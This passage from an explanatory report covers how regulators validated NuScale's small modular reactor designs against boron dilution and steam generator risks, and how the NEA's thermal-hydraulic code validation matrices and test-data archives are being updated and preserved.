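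They also disagreed about data from two older European rigs. The Finnish rig VEERA had measured where boric acid collects during boiling in a VVER core. Lu objected that VEERA had a 12-foot core with about 10 centimetres of water above it, while NuScale has a 6-foot core under 10 feet of water. The supervisor answered that the dimensions did not matter because NuScale used the data only to show that boron mixes well wherever water boils.

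For the small amount of boron that steam carries away, NuScale used a formula based partly on the German BORAN rig. Lu noted that water flowed through BORAN almost a hundred times faster than it boils off in NuScale, and that the formula gave half the loss seen in other measurements. The supervisor replied that faster flow creates more surface between steam and water, so the formula overstates the loss, and that the other measurements represented an equilibrium that the plant would not approach. His arguments are reasonable for each rig, but he was using them to justify applying data from a different reactor. The 1996 matrix had already rated no integral facility as suitable for checking boron mixing.

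*Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (March-Leuba (2020)), a memorandum by the ACRS member who led on the issue, described three ways in which a rising water level could restart natural circulation and sweep diluted water into the core. He wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had fully analysed them. The ACRS also disagreed with three of the staff's responses to its boron letter (ACRS (2020)).

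### The redesign of 2025

NuScale then applied for approval of the US460, a more powerful version with a thermal power of 250 megawatts per module. More power means more decay heat, so the boron is diluted faster if the mass of water is the same. The new version has riser holes at several heights, and baskets in the containment hold boron that dissolves into the condensed water before it returns to the vessel. In 2020 Lu had suggested a passive device to add boron.

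ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025) concluded that these changes had resolved the problem. NuScale no longer needed the exemption it had requested for the older design, whose chain reaction could restart at up to 2 per cent power if the most important control rod stuck and the core cooled for a day or two. However, the calculated margin was small. The NRC staff checked it with computational fluid dynamics, which divides the water into far finer cells than a system code does, and the committee asked NuScale to quantify the pessimistic assumptions behind its result. The evidence that the baskets work well enough therefore still comes largely from calculation, with some support from older tests of boron mixing. The NRC approved the design in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule.

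The regulator reached a different compromise on the steam generators, accepting a limit on operation in place of part of the validation. Water boils inside their coiled tubes, and at low power the flow can swing back and forth and wear the tubes. In 2020 the ACRS judged that the generators' performance had not been sufficiently validated. Five years later NuScale had not shown by test that the plant could avoid harmful swings. The company will instead count the hours spent in those conditions, stop at a fixed limit and inspect the tubes. The committee expects the first module to provide further evidence.

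### The matrices and the newest designs

The CSNI has begun updating its matrices, but slowly. Its parent agency, the NEA, first reviewed their content in 2023, 29 years after the separate-effects matrix appeared, and warned in slides that updating and extending them would "need resources" (NEA (2024)). By then, an expert group on small reactors had named four areas where member countries needed help: harmonising regulation, safety issues common to several designs, experimental campaigns, and benchmarks for checking codes (NEA (2023)).

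NEA's *Advancing the CSNI Code Validation Matrix* reports that a task group led by Fulvio Mascari first met in person in September 2025. The NEA says the group will add recent data for existing water-cooled reactors and for small ones, including their passive systems, and look for gaps in the present matrices. Regulators assessing small reactors in 2026 therefore cannot yet rely on an updated matrix.

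Experiments continue in the agency's joint projects, which Nakamura (2024) lists for 2024 as ATLAS3, ETHARINUS, RBHT, THEMIS, PANDA, ROSAU and FACE. All seven concern water-cooled reactors. ATLAS3 and ETHARINUS use the whole-circuit rigs ATLAS and PKL respectively, RBHT studies the reflooding of a rod bundle, and THEMIS and PANDA study containments. ROSAU deals with molten debris and FACE with the remains of the Fukushima reactors. A new Standard Problem uses ACME, a Chinese model of a passive plant derived from the AP1000, and a benchmark on the Italian PERSEO rig tests how well codes simulate a heat exchanger submerged in a pool.

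The matrix update also does not cover reactors cooled by molten salt, liquid metal or gas. Their developers have to justify their own experiments one at a time. Kairos Power, for example, submitted its method for scaling tests of a salt-cooled reactor, and the ACRS wrote to the NRC about it in May 2020 (NRC, *ACRS 2020 Letter Reports*). The NRC has adapted its own codes for non-water reactors, but in 2024 its report on verifying and validating the systems-analysis codes was still unfinished.

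The newer Part 53 of the American regulations keeps the principle of section 50.43(e). eCFR's *Design requirements* allows applicants to use analysis, test programmes, prototypes, operating experience or a combination, and requires them to consider "interdependent effects throughout the commercial nuclear plant". A developer with no matrix to consult must still identify those effects, which is the step NuScale got wrong.

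### Closed rigs and missing data

Extending the matrices also depends on old experiments that nobody can repeat, because LOFT, Semiscale, LOBI, BETHSY and the full-size facility at Mannheim have all closed. If a facility's records are lost, code teams cannot use its tests, even if the matrix still lists them.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's Data Bank, which distributes the test data, holds only part of what the matrices recommend. The NEA's *CSNI Code Validation Matrix of Separate Effects Test Data* lists 17 facilities, compared with 187 in the catalogue used to build the matrix. At least four of the 17, including CORA and Phébus, are severe-accident rigs. FEBA, PERICLES and FLECHT-SEASET, which together supply much of the reflood evidence, are not on the list, though their owners or other agencies may still hold the data. The agency last revised the list's content in October 2010.

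Coverage of integral tests is better. NEA's *CSNI Code Validation Matrix of Thermo-Hydraulic Codes for LWR LOCA and Transients* lists 18 facilities, including LOFT, LOBI, BETHSY, PKL and two power plants. Both lists carry a warning that some experimental data is missing, and users have to request copies because their distribution is restricted.

European laboratories tried to prevent further losses through the CERTA project, which the European Commission funded under its 1998–2002 research programme. Addabbo, Annunziato and colleagues explain in *Consolidation of Integral System Experimental Databases for Reactor Thermal-Hydraulic Safety Analysis* that experienced staff were leaving and that computers were changing so fast that some storage formats had become almost unreadable. They also doubted that anyone would pay for such large experimental programmes again.

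Ten organisations took part, and together they held results from ten facilities, including PKL, BETHSY, SPES, LOBI, Mannheim and PACTEL, a Finnish model of the VVER. They wrote programs to convert several of the old formats and put the data into STRESA, an online database. Each laboratory kept its part of the database on its own server, which let owners control who saw their data but meant that a part could disappear if its laboratory closed or stopped maintaining the server.

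An analyst needs more than the measurements to model a rig. Addabbo and colleagues list the rig's dimensions and materials, the starting conditions and the position of each instrument among the requirements, and STRESA could also store drawings and analysis reports. *AP600 Design Certification Program SPES-2 Tests Final Data Report* (Conway, Hundal and colleagues, 1997) even records what the operators checked the day before each test. Few later users will need that detail, but such a report lets them settle questions about the rig that its designers are no longer available to answer.

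Mascari and colleagues consider access to the recommended data essential, partly because newcomers to the field need it to learn. The agency now runs the THEMPo project, which collects and checks the descriptions that go with old measurements, and holds training seminars for younger engineers.
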